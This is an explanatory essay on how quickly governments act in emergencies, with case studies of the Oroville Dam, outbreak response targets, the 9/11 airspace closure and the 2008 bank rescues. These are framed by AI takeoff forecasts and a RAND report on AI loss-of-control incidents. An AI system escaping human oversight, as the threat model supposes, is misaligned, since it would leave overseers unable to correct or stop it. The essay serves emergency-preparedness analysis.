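# How fast governments act in emergencies, and whether they could act in time during a months-long AI takeoff

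## How the speed of an emergency response is measured

An emergency response is an action a government takes to stop or limit a sudden harm, such as grounding aircraft, closing a bank, or moving people out of a contaminated town. Governments have acted within minutes of learning of a danger, but they have also let months of warnings go by. Economists, disaster researchers and public health officials have tried to measure these delays. In 2026, officials took the first emergency actions against artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some forecasters think AI could go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within months, which would leave governments little time for delay.

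### Where the clock starts

A government's response time in an emergency usually has several correct values, depending on which events it is measured between. In February 2017 the operators of Oroville Dam in northern California shut the gates of its main spillway and found a large hole in the concrete. Four days later the lake reached the top of an emergency spillway that had never been used, and the next day officials in three counties told people downstream to leave. That warning came five days after the hole was found, but between one and two days after the water reached the emergency spillway. *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation* (Sorensen and Mileti, 2018), which reconstructed these events for the US Army Corps of Engineers, found a second ambiguity in earlier research, which had not separated the time officials need to decide on a warning from the time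 they need to get the warning system running. A published delay could therefore cover the decision alone or both steps.

Hurricane evacuations show how much a measured delay depends on the starting point. *Community Response to Hurricane Threat*, a study of when local officials in the United States tell people to evacuate, measured delays relative to the National Hurricane Center's bulletins. Nearly 30% of the jurisdictions had told people to evacuate before the Center issued its hurricane warning, so their delay is negative when measured from that warning.

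In these cases, response time starts at the *first credible warning*, which is when a competent person or body first told officials, with evidence, that the harm was likely or under way. The hole at Oroville would not count as a warning of a flood, because the operators then still expected the lake to hold the coming rain. A rumour would not count either, nor would a worry that an engineer never passed on.

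The total delay from that point has three parts. *Warning delay* runs from the first credible warning to when the responsible officials accept that there is an emergency. *Decision time* runs from that acceptance to the first binding official order. *Execution time* runs from the order to its effect in the world. Economists have long divided delay in much the same way. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), a Brookings paper on whether governments should try to steer the economy, quotes Milton Friedman on the lags between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and effect.

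In an invented example, solvent leaks into the river upstream of a town early on a Friday. At 08:00 on Monday, a laboratory sends the county health office test results showing that the tap water is unsafe. The office doubts the sample, asks for another, and does not accept that it has an emergency until 08:00 on Wednesday. At 11:00 that day, the director orders the water company to shut its river intake and flush the pipes from a reservoir. The tap water is clean by 17:00.

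| Stretch | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning delay | Monday 08:00 | Wednesday 08:00 | 48 hours |
| Decision time | Wednesday 08:00 | Wednesday 11:00 | 3 hours |
| Execution time | Wednesday 11:00 | Wednesday 17:00 | 6 hours |
| Total | Monday 08:00 | Wednesday 17:00 | 57 hours |

The director can truthfully say that the office acted within three hours, but a resident who drank the water from Friday onward will say it took more than five days. Splitting the response time into stages also shows where the delays were. A faster valve would have saved minutes, while trusting the first sample would have saved two days.

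Friedman's first lag starts at the need for action, which comes earlier than any warning. Starting at the warning is fairer to officials, who cannot act on what nobody has told them, but it leaves out the time taken to detect the emergency, which can be most of the delay. Public health workers include detection in their 7-1-7 target. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* sets the target at seven days to detect a suspected outbreak, one day to notify the responsible authority and seven days to complete the early response. Lamorde (2023) applied it to a 2022 outbreak in Uganda of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola. The outbreak began on 5 August, health workers detected it and notified the authorities on 17 September, and the early response was complete on 26 September. Lamorde puts the time to detection at 46 days, though the dates are 43 apart. By those dates, Uganda completed the early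 response 52 days after the outbreak began and nine days after detecting it.

A long warning delay is not always a fault, because officials may be spending part of it on checks they ought to make. People at Oroville fled a flood that never came. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) examines the trade-off between acting early and waiting for better information about tropical storms. Forecasts improve as a storm gets closer, so an emergency manager who needs less time to prepare can decide later, with a better forecast, and can expect a lower combined cost of preparations and storm damage. A short execution time therefore brings the effect sooner and also lets officials wait for better evidence and still act in time.

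### Levers, authority, protocols and triggers

Four terms describe what officials may already have when a warning arrives. A *lever* is a physical, financial or legal means by which one order reliably produces the wanted effect. The river intake in the invented town is a lever. If the townspeople drew their water from four thousand private wells instead, the director could sign the same order at the same hour, but most people would keep drinking the water, and execution time would stretch to days or weeks.

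The director also needs *standing authority*, a legal power in force before the crisis, to give the order. Without it, the three hours of decision time would have to include a county council meeting or a bill in the state legislature.

A *standing protocol* is a written procedure, fixed and usually rehearsed in advance, that states who does what when a trigger occurs. The *trigger* is the event or measured threshold that activates the protocol or the legal power. Suppose the county had agreed years earlier to shut the intake as soon as any reading exceeded a certain level of solvent, and to take the second sample afterward. Most of the 48 hours of warning delay would disappear, because the county would already have decided what counts as an emergency. Sorensen and Mileti traced part of the delay at Oroville to the counties' lack of hazard maps, planning scenarios, prewritten warning messages,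 and drills.

Collecting the data for a trigger also takes time. A reference guide from the 7-1-7 Alliance (2024) gives the example of a district with an alert threshold of 50 malaria cases per 100,000 people. Because clinics' figures are combined once a week, the guide dates the outbreak to the last day of the week in which cases passed the threshold. If cases passed it on the first day of that week, the official measurement of response time starts nearly a week later.

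For AI the difficulty is more basic. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should set off an emergency response, and no agreement on which warning signs matter most. *Loss of control* here means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) had urged the US government to adopt what this section calls standing protocols with triggers, by writing plans for particular AI emergencies and naming the "red-lines" that would activate them. It also called for regular drills.

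### What an AI takeoff is, and how long it might last

An *AI takeoff* is a period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research help build better systems, which do the research faster still.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom wrote the speed as a fraction:

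rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to grow, at first because success would attract money and people, and later because the AI would contribute its own work. He also expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall, so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world, and the writer Kevin Kelly argued that slower processes would soon limit what quicker thinking could achieve. The guide describes Bostrom's argument as unconvincing.

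More recent forecasts quantify the same disagreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the path from an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a leading company's whole programming staff, to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The result depends heavily on whether each doubling in how much AI speeds up research takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, the doublings take 3, 2.1, 1.47 months and so on, and their total never exceeds ten months, however many there are. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the total has no such limit.

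The forecasters considered one part of the feedback loop separately, the AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. With their middle estimates, that skill alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the one before, though in 38% of their simulations the doublings sped up instead. These figures exclude the additional effect of growth in computing power. Some simulated takeoffs took only months, while others began as an explosion but stalled until more computing power became available. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the results by judgement and gave a 30% chance that the path from automated coder to superintelligence would take under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three. The estimates are rough, since the group described many of the model's inputs as intuitive guesses. When it later allowed for the time needed to retrain a model after each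 improvement, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario the same group had published in April 2025, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave a personal median of two years for that path and a one-in-five chance that it takes more than about ten years.

The length of a takeoff also depends on where the count starts. An Open Philanthropy report counts from AI that is below human level but already hugely important, and stops at human level, roughly where Bostrom starts. Lifland's two years also start before human level. The median for the first part, from an automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, was about a year and a quarter. That leaves about nine months to reach superintelligence, although subtracting medians gives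 only an approximate answer, as Lifland pointed out about similar figures. So a takeoff lasting months from human level is close to the middle of Lifland's expectations, but others expect a much slower one.

A months-long takeoff is also the kind in which the speed of governments matters most. A takeoff of minutes or days would be over before a cabinet could meet, so only arrangements already in place could affect it. One lasting several decades would give legislatures time to pass laws and replace those that failed. In six months, officials could receive a warning, give an order and see it take effect, but a delay at any stage would matter a great deal. A ten-week delay in the warning would use up more than a third of a six-month takeoff, but only a small part of a danger that takes ten years to build up. By the time officials ordered someone to stop the AI system, it would also be more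 capable than when they first heard about it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that the world would have to meet such challenges far faster than its institutions normally work, with little time for long deliberation or trial and error. The record of past emergencies can help us judge whether governments could keep up.

### How the choice of cases distorts the record

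The cases run from the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 to the AI emergencies of 2026. They are well known, have public records with usable times, and include both quick and slow responses. They are not a random sample, which biases the conclusions they can support.

People remember famous fast actions, but a ministry that reads a warning, files it and does nothing leaves little record. Without an order, its decision time has no end point, so the episode is left out of any comparison of decision times. The remaining cases make governments look faster than they are. They can also mislead about what makes a response fast. If every fast case had a lever and a standing authority, that would suggest both matter, but other officials may have had both and still done nothing, and such episodes seldom become case studies.

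Public health offers a partial corrective, because the 7-1-7 method is meant to time every outbreak, including unremarkable ones. The organisation Resolve to Save Lives had supported its use in nearly 90 countries by May 2026 (Global Health NOW, 2026). The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a review of 41 public health events, in which 54% met the seven-day target for detection, 71% met the one-day target for notification, and 49% met the seven-day target for early response. No comparable count exists for bank failures, cyberattacks or AI.

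Hindsight also distorts the record. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". Before the event, the same signal is mixed in with many others that point elsewhere, most of which are later forgotten because nothing came of them. An official who set aside fifty false alarms and one true one looks negligent only if the false alarms have been forgotten.

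Hindsight is most likely to distort the date of the first credible warning, because someone has to choose that warning afterwards. The best protection is to date it by the information officials had at the time, and to give two dates where the record supports both. Moving the date by a week changes the warning delay by a week but doesn't affect the other two intervals. It can also be hard to date when officials accepted the warning, because they rarely write down when they changed their minds. Execution time is usually the most reliable of the three intervals, since orders are dated and their effects tend to leave records.

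## Closing United States airspace on 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, 19 members of the terrorist group al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners over the eastern United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Civilian air traffic managers cleared the country's airspace within hours. The military tried to intercept the hijacked aircraft that morning but reached none of them. Investigators later used tapes, radar data and logs from both efforts to time most of the steps to the minute.

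### From the first hijacking to an empty sky

According to the 9/11 Commission, the first sign of trouble came at 8:14 a.m., when the pilots of American Airlines Flight 11, bound from Boston to Los Angeles, stopped answering their controller. The controller worked at Boston Center, one of 22 regional centres from which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs air traffic. At 8:21 the hijackers switched off the plane's transponder, which broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude. The controller thought something was seriously wrong, but did not suspect a hijacking until just before 8:25, when a hijacker's announcement to the passengers went out over the radio. At 8:28 Boston Center reported the hijacking to the FAA's national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia. Flight 11 hit the North Tower at 8:46.

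The hijacker had begun by saying "We have some planes", but the controller could not make out the words. A colleague replayed the tape, and Boston Center confirmed the wording to the Command Center at 9:05, two minutes after United Airlines Flight 175 hit the South Tower. Nearly everyone at the White House told the Commission that they knew at once the second crash was not an accident.

Regional managers acted first. By 9:05 New York Center had closed its airspace to all traffic, according to the manager who ordered it, interviewed for McGee's article *9/11* (2021). This measure, called "ATC Zero", is normally used for equipment failures. Boston Center stopped departures from its own airports. At 9:25, with American Airlines Flight 77 missing, a manager at the Command Center asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted a national ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. The Command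 Center issued the order while executives at headquarters discussed it. Flight 77 hit the Pentagon at 9:37. The Command Center learned of the crash from the news at 9:42, and its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport.

About 4,500 aircraft were in the air. Sliney told McGee that 700 of them landed within ten minutes. Norman Mineta, the Secretary of Transportation, testified at the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2003) that another 2,800 landed in the next 50 minutes. On those figures, more than three-quarters landed in about an hour. Monte Belger, then the FAA's acting deputy administrator, told the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004) that by 12:16 p.m. the sky was empty except for military and essential emergency flights. However, *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001),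 in the trade publication AIN, put the last landing in the continental United States at 2:07 p.m., so a few other aircraft may have been flying after 12:16.

| Stretch | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning delay | 8:28, Command Center hears of the first hijacking | 9:03, second impact | 35 minutes |
| Decision time, New York airspace | 9:03 | 9:05 | 2 minutes |
| Decision time, national ground stop | 9:03 | 9:25 | 22 minutes |
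| Decision time, landing order | 9:03 | 9:42 | 39 minutes |
| Execution time, landing order | 9:42 | 12:16 | 2 hours 34 minutes |

The length of the warning delay depends on which event counts as the first warning. The 8:28 call concerned a single hijacking, and earlier hijackers had usually wanted to land and negotiate. If the evidence of a wider attack began with the second impact, the delay was close to zero.

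The orders cleared the airspace but did not stop any of the four hijacked planes. All four had taken off by 8:42, well before the national ground stop. The hijackers seized the last of them, United Airlines Flight 93, at about 9:28, some 14 minutes before the landing order, and it crashed at 10:03 as its passengers fought to retake it. It is unknown whether the closure prevented further attacks, and Mineta called the evidence that it did "speculative at best".

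A simpler measure, warning pilots to secure their cockpits, might have done more for Flight 93. Soon after the second impact, Boston Center asked the Command Center to send that warning nationwide. Commissioners put the request at 9:16, 12 minutes before the hijackers took over Flight 93. The Commission found no evidence that the Command Center acted on the request, and Sliney and the facility manager, John White, both testified that they never heard of it. A warning from United's dispatcher did reach the plane at 9:24.

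Reopening the airspace took much longer than closing it. On 12 September the FAA let diverted flights continue to their destinations. Airlines could resume normal service at 11 a.m. on 13 September, just over two days after the landing order, but only at airports that had passed a new security check. According to AIN's log, Mineta also cleared private aircraft to fly that morning, then reversed the decision at about 11 a.m. because the FBI and CIA objected. A week after the attacks only 60% of commercial flights had returned, and Reagan National Airport in Washington was still closed.

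### Who gave the order

Several officials later took or received credit for grounding the planes. Mineta testified that he had given the FAA "the final order" at about 9:45. Slate (2002) credited Belger instead. In a follow-up article that autumn, AIN reported that Jane Garvey, the head of the FAA, had issued the ground stop after a spoken order from Mineta.

| Account | National ground stop | Landing order |
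|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission | Command Center, 9:25, without waiting for headquarters | Sliney, after hearing of the Pentagon crash at 9:42 |
| Mineta's testimony to the 9/11 Commission | FAA, before the Pentagon crash | Mineta, about 9:45 |
| AIN | Garvey, 9:26 by voice and 9:29 in writing | 9:45, nobody named |
| Slate | Not separated from the landing order | Belger, 15 minutes before Mineta heard of the attacks |
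| McGee | Sliney, 9:04 | FAA, 9:42 |

Slate's timing cannot be right. Mineta heard of the first crash shortly after 8:45, so Belger would have had to ground the country's aircraft at about 8:30, before the first crash. The Commission found that Belger had not heard of a confirmed hijacking before he saw the first crash reported on television. Mineta's memory for times is also doubtful. He recalled reaching the White House shelter at 9:20 and hearing Vice President Dick Cheney there five or six minutes later, but the Commission concluded that Cheney did not enter the tunnel leading to the shelter until 9:37.

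Farmer, Azzarello and Kara (2008), in *Real Heroes, Fake Stories*, wrote that when something went well that morning, "an amazing number of people took credit". They had worked on the Commission's staff and were defending their own finding that Sliney acted alone. But Belger's testimony supports them, and he had no obvious reason to give Sliney the credit. He told the Commission that Sliney had the authority and made the right call, and that people at the Department of Transportation were reaching the same conclusion at the same time. Most likely several officials made the same decision within a few minutes, and Sliney's order went out first. Apart from Slate's version, the accounts differ by only about three minutes on when the landing order was given. The more important disagreement is over whether the order needed approval. On the Commission's account, it didn't have to wait for a cabinet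 secretary.

### Why one order was enough

The Command Center already managed the daily flow of air traffic across the country. Its staff could pass an order to the regional centres, whose controllers were in radio contact with the airliners in their areas. Airlines repeated the order to their crews over their own data links. The order worked through these connections because nearly everyone who received it was willing to obey.

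The order also required pilots to do something familiar, since all of those in the air were going to land somewhere that day anyway. AIN reported that most airliners continued to their destinations. Southwest Airlines had to divert only three planes. Exceptionally clear weather in the northeast also helped. Controllers had less control over small aircraft that took off from airfields without towers, and the next day two F-16 fighters escorted a Cessna to the ground in West Virginia because its pilot had defied the ban.

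Sliney also had standing authority, or believed so and nobody objected. Sliney had worked in air traffic since 1964, but this was Sliney's first day as national operations manager. Sliney told the 9/11 Commission that the national ground stop was "a matter of scope, not of unfamiliarity with the remedy". Managers routinely issued ground stops, and that morning they had already stopped traffic along most of the East Coast. The landing order went further, and Sliney said it came from the supervisors and specialists on the floor, who were looking for something more to do when they heard about the attack on the Pentagon.

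Cold War plans for clearing the sky probably contributed less than they first appeared to. In 1971 the FAA and the military adopted a plan called SCATANA for grounding all civil aircraft in a defence emergency. AIN first reported that officials had used SCATANA's main procedures without invoking it by name. It later reported that the officials were probably unaware of the plan, and that the FAA had since retrieved it from its archives. Their actions still matched the plan closely, which suggests that experienced controllers with a national command centre could work out most of the steps themselves.

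The country had also rehearsed grounding civil aircraft, for up to 12 hours each time, in air defence exercises in 1960, 1961 and 1962. Airlines had more than two months' notice of the 1961 exercise, so it did not test speed. Air & Space's *The Day Nobody Flew* describes a closer parallel in 1962, when controllers practised landing hundreds of Air Force training jets imitating airliners. Controllers later stopped practising this, and by 2001 the procedure was long forgotten.

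### The military response

On paper, the military had a better-defined procedure than Sliney did. The FAA and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, had a protocol for hijackings. The pilot was expected to alert a controller, by radio or by setting the transponder to a special code. The controller would tell supervisors, who would pass the report up to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters. The coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command centre for a fighter escort. The command centre would seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense, and the order would then go down NORAD's chain of command. The fighters would follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it.

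The protocol assumed that the hijacked plane would be easy to find, that officials would have time to consult, and that the hijackers would want to land. All three assumptions were wrong on 11 September. Boston Center bypassed the chain and reached NORAD's northeastern sector directly at 8:37. The military had nine minutes' notice before Flight 11 hit the North Tower, the most it had for any of the four hijackings. It learned of the second plane at about the moment of impact. Three minutes before the third hit the Pentagon, it learned by chance that the plane was missing, and nobody told it about the fourth until after the crash.

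The fighters lost some time because of bad information. At 9:21 Boston Center passed on a mistaken report that Flight 11 was still flying and heading for Washington. NORAD launched fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia to meet it, but they followed a generic flight plan east over the ocean. They were about 150 miles from the Pentagon when Flight 77 hit it.

The response to Flight 93 shows how much depended on who had authority to act. At 9:36 Cleveland Center, which was tracking the plane, asked the Command Center whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base itself. The Command Center answered that people well above them had to make that decision. Six minutes later the Command Center ordered 4,500 aircraft to land without asking anyone. At 9:49 one of its staff again suggested to headquarters that someone should decide about fighters, and was told that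 "everybody just left the room". Headquarters never requested fighters. The military first heard of Flight 93 at 10:07, four minutes after it crashed and 33 minutes after FAA headquarters heard of it.

The order to shoot down hijacked planes was slow for a different reason: it was held up on its way to the pilots. Cheney authorised it almost instantly when a military aide asked, between 10:10 and 10:15, though Flight 93 had already crashed. The authorisation reached NORAD's northeastern sector at 10:31. According to *FAA Awareness*, an account drawn from tapes and interviews, the sector's commander, unsure of the order's implications, held it back from the operations floor for several minutes, and two officers below him withheld it from the pilots over Washington and New York because they did not know how the pilots should carry it out. Other fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base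 at 10:42 with permission to fire, which came through the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command.

Commission staff estimated that Flight 93 would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. The only fighters over the city then were from Langley, and their pilots did not know the threat came from hijacked airliners.

Commission staff found that most managers at FAA headquarters remembered little or nothing of their roles in the hijack protocol. Jeff Griffith, the FAA's former deputy director of air traffic control, replied that field managers took refresher training every year. Both accounts may be true, because the training covered the kind of hijacking the protocol was written for.

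### The warnings of summer 2001

Civilian managers acted quickly after 8:28 that morning, but the government was slow if its response is timed from the summer. Intelligence about a coming al-Qaeda attack began to arrive at the end of May, according to General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, although analysts expected the attack mainly overseas. In July the military moved ships out of Bahrain in response.

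At the start of July, White House counterterrorism officials briefed the FAA's head of security. On 24 July the FAA began sending airlines and airports information circulars, which required no action and said the agency had no credible information about plans to attack US civil aviation. The FAA could have issued security directives, which airlines and airports had to follow, but it issued no relevant ones. On 6 August the President received a brief titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in the United States", which mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings.

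The most specific warning came from the FBI's Minneapolis office, which had arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had sought training on a commercial airliner. On 18 August, agents there told FBI headquarters that they believed Moussaoui and others were conspiring to seize a plane. On 27 August, a supervisor said he was trying to keep Moussaoui from flying a plane into the World Trade Center. Belger testified that neither message reached him.

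The 18 August memo could reasonably be counted as the first credible warning, because it gave officials evidence of a plot under way. The warning delay would then be 24 days rather than 35 minutes. However, the memo did not give a date or identify the other plotters, and it is easier to pick out in hindsight.

The FAA had the legal power and practical ways to act on a warning. Its rules allowed blades under four inches in the cabin, including box cutters, although the airlines' own guidelines prohibited box cutters. A computerised screening system selected about half the hijackers, but this led only to extra attention to their checked bags. After the attacks, the FAA introduced stricter screening for passengers the system selected.

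Commissioners and officials disagreed about why the agency had not done so earlier. Belger said the FAA had never been reluctant to issue directives when it had information to base them on. Commissioner John Lehman said it did have the information. He said the intelligence behind the August brief had reached the FAA's security office, but an assistant to Garvey had filtered it out.

Better information could also have sped up the response that morning. Sliney told the Commission that the biggest surprise was a hijacker who could fly the plane, and that he would have shut down traffic "a lot sooner" if anyone had suggested this beforehand. Flight 93 left Newark at 8:42, more than 40 minutes late and 14 minutes after the Command Center first heard of a hijacking. A national ground stop during those 14 minutes would have kept it on the ground.

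## The bank rescues of September and October 2008

A bank promises to repay its depositors on demand but lends most of their money out for years. If too many depositors ask for their money at once, the bank runs out of cash, even if its assets are worth more than its debts. The first to withdraw get paid, so anyone who suspects trouble has a reason to hurry, and the result is a bank run. A lender of last resort, usually the central bank, can stop a run by lending the bank cash against its assets as collateral. If the assets have lost too much value, a loan is not enough, and the bank needs new capital, which is money from investors or the state that it does not have to repay.

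In the autumn of 2008, runs hit financial firms in the United States and Europe. Some of the largest American firms affected were investment banks and an insurer, which relied heavily on short-term funding from other firms. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), rescued one of them in a day under a 1932 law, but other measures had to wait for Congress.

### A year of warnings

Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* dates the start of the crisis to 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds invested in American subprime debt (loans to borrowers with poor credit). That autumn, state insurance regulators found growing losses at American International Group (AIG), the world's largest insurer, which had invested cash in mortgage securities. In November they told AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The supervisor had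 its own worries about AIG's contracts insuring other firms against losses on mortgage debt, but the lead state regulator said the supervisor did not pass them on. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that neither the states nor the supervisor told the Fed about AIG's problems before the summer of 2008.

The clearest warning came in March 2008, when a run almost destroyed the investment bank Bear Stearns. Thomas Baxter, general counsel of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told the official inquiry into the crisis that the Fed's Board authorised a loan on Friday 14 March to keep the firm out of bankruptcy (Baxter 2010). JPMorgan Chase then bought Bear Stearns with the help of a $29 billion loan from the New York Fed. The Fed also began lending to other investment banks and sent monitors into them. In June it tested how Lehman Brothers, the firm that most officials expected to fail next,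 would cope with a run. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010), Lehman would have lost $66 billion in the simulated run and had only $51 billion to cover the outflow.

In 2008 the United States had a resolution law for ordinary banks but not for investment banks or the parent companies of insurers. A resolution law lets officials take over a failing company, keep its essential parts running, and make its owners and creditors bear the losses. Officials knew about the gap. On 11 July the Treasury's general counsel, Robert Hoyt, suggested in an email that the government might need some kind of "receivership option" for Lehman. Fortune's *Why the Fed saved AIG and not Lehman* (2010) reports that Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, and other policymakers had been asking for such a power since the crisis began.

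In July Congress showed it could act by letting the Treasury support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies that the government took over on 7 September. A law to support Wall Street firms would have been harder to pass because the Bear Stearns rescue had been unpopular. That rescue had also worked, which probably made a new law seem less urgent. CNNMoney (2008) judged that Congress would never have passed that autumn's rescue law without the fall in share prices after Lehman's collapse.

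Officials also feared that preparing for a failure would cause one. In August they wanted details of Lehman's derivatives, the contracts that tied it to thousands of other firms. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, the Lehman chapter of its final report, describes a New York Fed official worrying that even forming an industry group to advise on a default could "spook the market". A public request for power to close investment banks would have carried the same risk. On 5 September, ten days before Lehman went bankrupt, Fed staff were still arranging to write a "playbook" for the failure of an investment bank.

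Britain did pass a law after its own warning, which came in September 2007 when depositors queued outside the mortgage lender Northern Rock. By February 2008 Parliament had passed a temporary act that let the Treasury take over failing banks, and the Treasury used it that September on another lender, Bradford & Bingley. In the United States, a private buyer had agreed to take over Bear Stearns in a single weekend, so Congress had no failed firm to deal with.

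### What existing powers allowed

Lehman's last week began on 9 September with the news that a Korean bank would not invest in it, and its shares fell 45% that day. On the evening of Friday 12 September the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, told the heads of the largest banks that the government would not bail Lehman out and that they should find a solution themselves. By Sunday morning they were willing to finance about $50 billion of Lehman's assets that the British bank Barclays did not want, so that Barclays could buy the rest. Then the British regulator refused to approve the purchase. New York Fed officials told Lehman's executives to file for bankruptcy, and it did so before 2 a.m. on Monday 15 September. The Dow Jones share index fell 504 points that day.

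AIG's chief executive had already asked Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, for access to emergency loans on 29 July, though Geithner did not recall hearing of an acute crisis in their meetings. On 12 September AIG told the Fed that it could soon run out of cash. Over the weekend, estimates of what it needed rose from $20–40 billion to a worst case of $124 billion. Fed officials told AIG not to count on a loan. In one analysis, completed before Lehman failed, they had concluded that AIG was not important to the financial system as a whole.

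Lehman's bankruptcy changed their minds. On Monday Geithner asked bankers to arrange a private loan of about $75 billion, but by night officials had concluded that no private lender could provide it. On Tuesday morning Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner agreed that the Fed should lend, and the Board approved up to $85 billion. AIG's directors met at 5 p.m. and had until 8 p.m. to accept; ten of the eleven voted yes. The Federal Reserve (2008) announced the loan at 9 p.m., with terms that included a 79.9% stake in the company. The decision came less than a day after the private loan failed and four days after AIG's warning on 12 September.

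The Fed acted under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932. As Scott Alvarez, the Board's general counsel, explained (Alvarez (2010), in *Government assistance to AIG*), the section let the Fed lend to any person or company under five conditions:

- The Board had to find that circumstances were "unusual and exigent".
- At least five Board members had to vote for the loan.
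- The loan had to be "secured to the satisfaction of the Reserve Bank" making it.
- The borrower had to be unable to get adequate credit from other banks.
- The Board had to set the interest rate.

The Board had only five members at the time, so one vote against would have blocked the loan. Before 2008 the Fed had not lent under this section since the 1930s, but the power was still in force and the Fed did not need anyone else's approval. The Fed could also create the money it lent, and it could pay AIG in time to prevent defaults the next day.

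A congressional panel later concluded that the government had not exhausted the alternatives before rescuing AIG, Truthout's *Oversight panel feds jumped too soon to bail out AIG* reports. Help for the company eventually reached $182.3 billion. The government got back about $23.1 billion more than it paid out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*, but that figure does not account for the full economic cost, including the risk taxpayers carried.

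By then another run had started, this time on money market funds. These funds hold short-term debt, and their investors expect to get back a dollar for every dollar they put in, much as they would from a bank account. One large fund lost money on Lehman's debt and could no longer pay in full. Investors withdrew $439 billion from money market funds between 10 September and 1 October, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Account Guarantee Programs*.

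On 19 September the Treasury offered to guarantee money market funds for a fee, with up to $50 billion from its Exchange Stabilization Fund as backing. Congress had created the Stabilization Fund in 1934 to deal in gold and foreign currencies. The Treasury argued that the guarantee fit that fund's purpose because a run on money market funds threatened international financial stability. The President had to approve the plan, and did so in a single paragraph (Bush (2008), in *Memorandum on Use of the Department of the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund*). A guarantee can stop a run without any payout, because investors who expect to get their money back have less reason to withdraw it.

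### What needed Congress

Section 13(3) allowed the Fed to lend, but many banks needed capital, and the government had no general power to provide it. Paulson and Bernanke asked Congress for $700 billion. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow fell 777.68 points, its largest one-day point loss up to then, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008). Four days later the House passed an amended version by 263 to 171. Republicans still voted against it by 108 to 91, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 681*.

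The law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but the law was broad enough to let it buy bank shares instead, which it could do faster. On 14 October the Treasury announced it would spend up to $250 billion this way, half of it on nine of the largest banks. It made the first payments two weeks later.

| Measure | Legal basis | Announced or passed | Days after Lehman's failure |
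|---|---|---|---|
| Fed loan to AIG | Law of 1932 | 16 September | 1 |
| US guarantee of money market funds | Law of 1934 | 19 September | 4 |
| Irish bank guarantee | Cabinet decision, then a new law | 30 September | 15 |
| TARP | New law | 3 October | 18 |
| British rescue package | Treasury scheme | 8 October | 23 |
| US purchases of bank shares | TARP | 14 October | 29 |

Eighteen days is fast for a legislature but slow compared with the run on money market funds. Congress might have taken longer if share prices had not fallen so sharply after the first vote.

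### Britain's package and Ireland's guarantee

Britain began planning a general rescue in late September and announced it on 8 October. The package offered the banks new capital and guaranteed up to £250 billion of their borrowing. Meanwhile, the Bank of England made emergency loans to RBS and HBOS, two banks whose combined balance sheet was more than twice the country's annual output. These loans peaked at over £60 billion, according to the National Audit Office (2009). On 13 October the Treasury committed £37 billion of capital to RBS, HBOS and Lloyds TSB. The banks sold the shares to raise this capital between November 2008 and January 2009, according to the Office for National Statistics. Until then, the emergency loans and the government's promise of capital had to support them.

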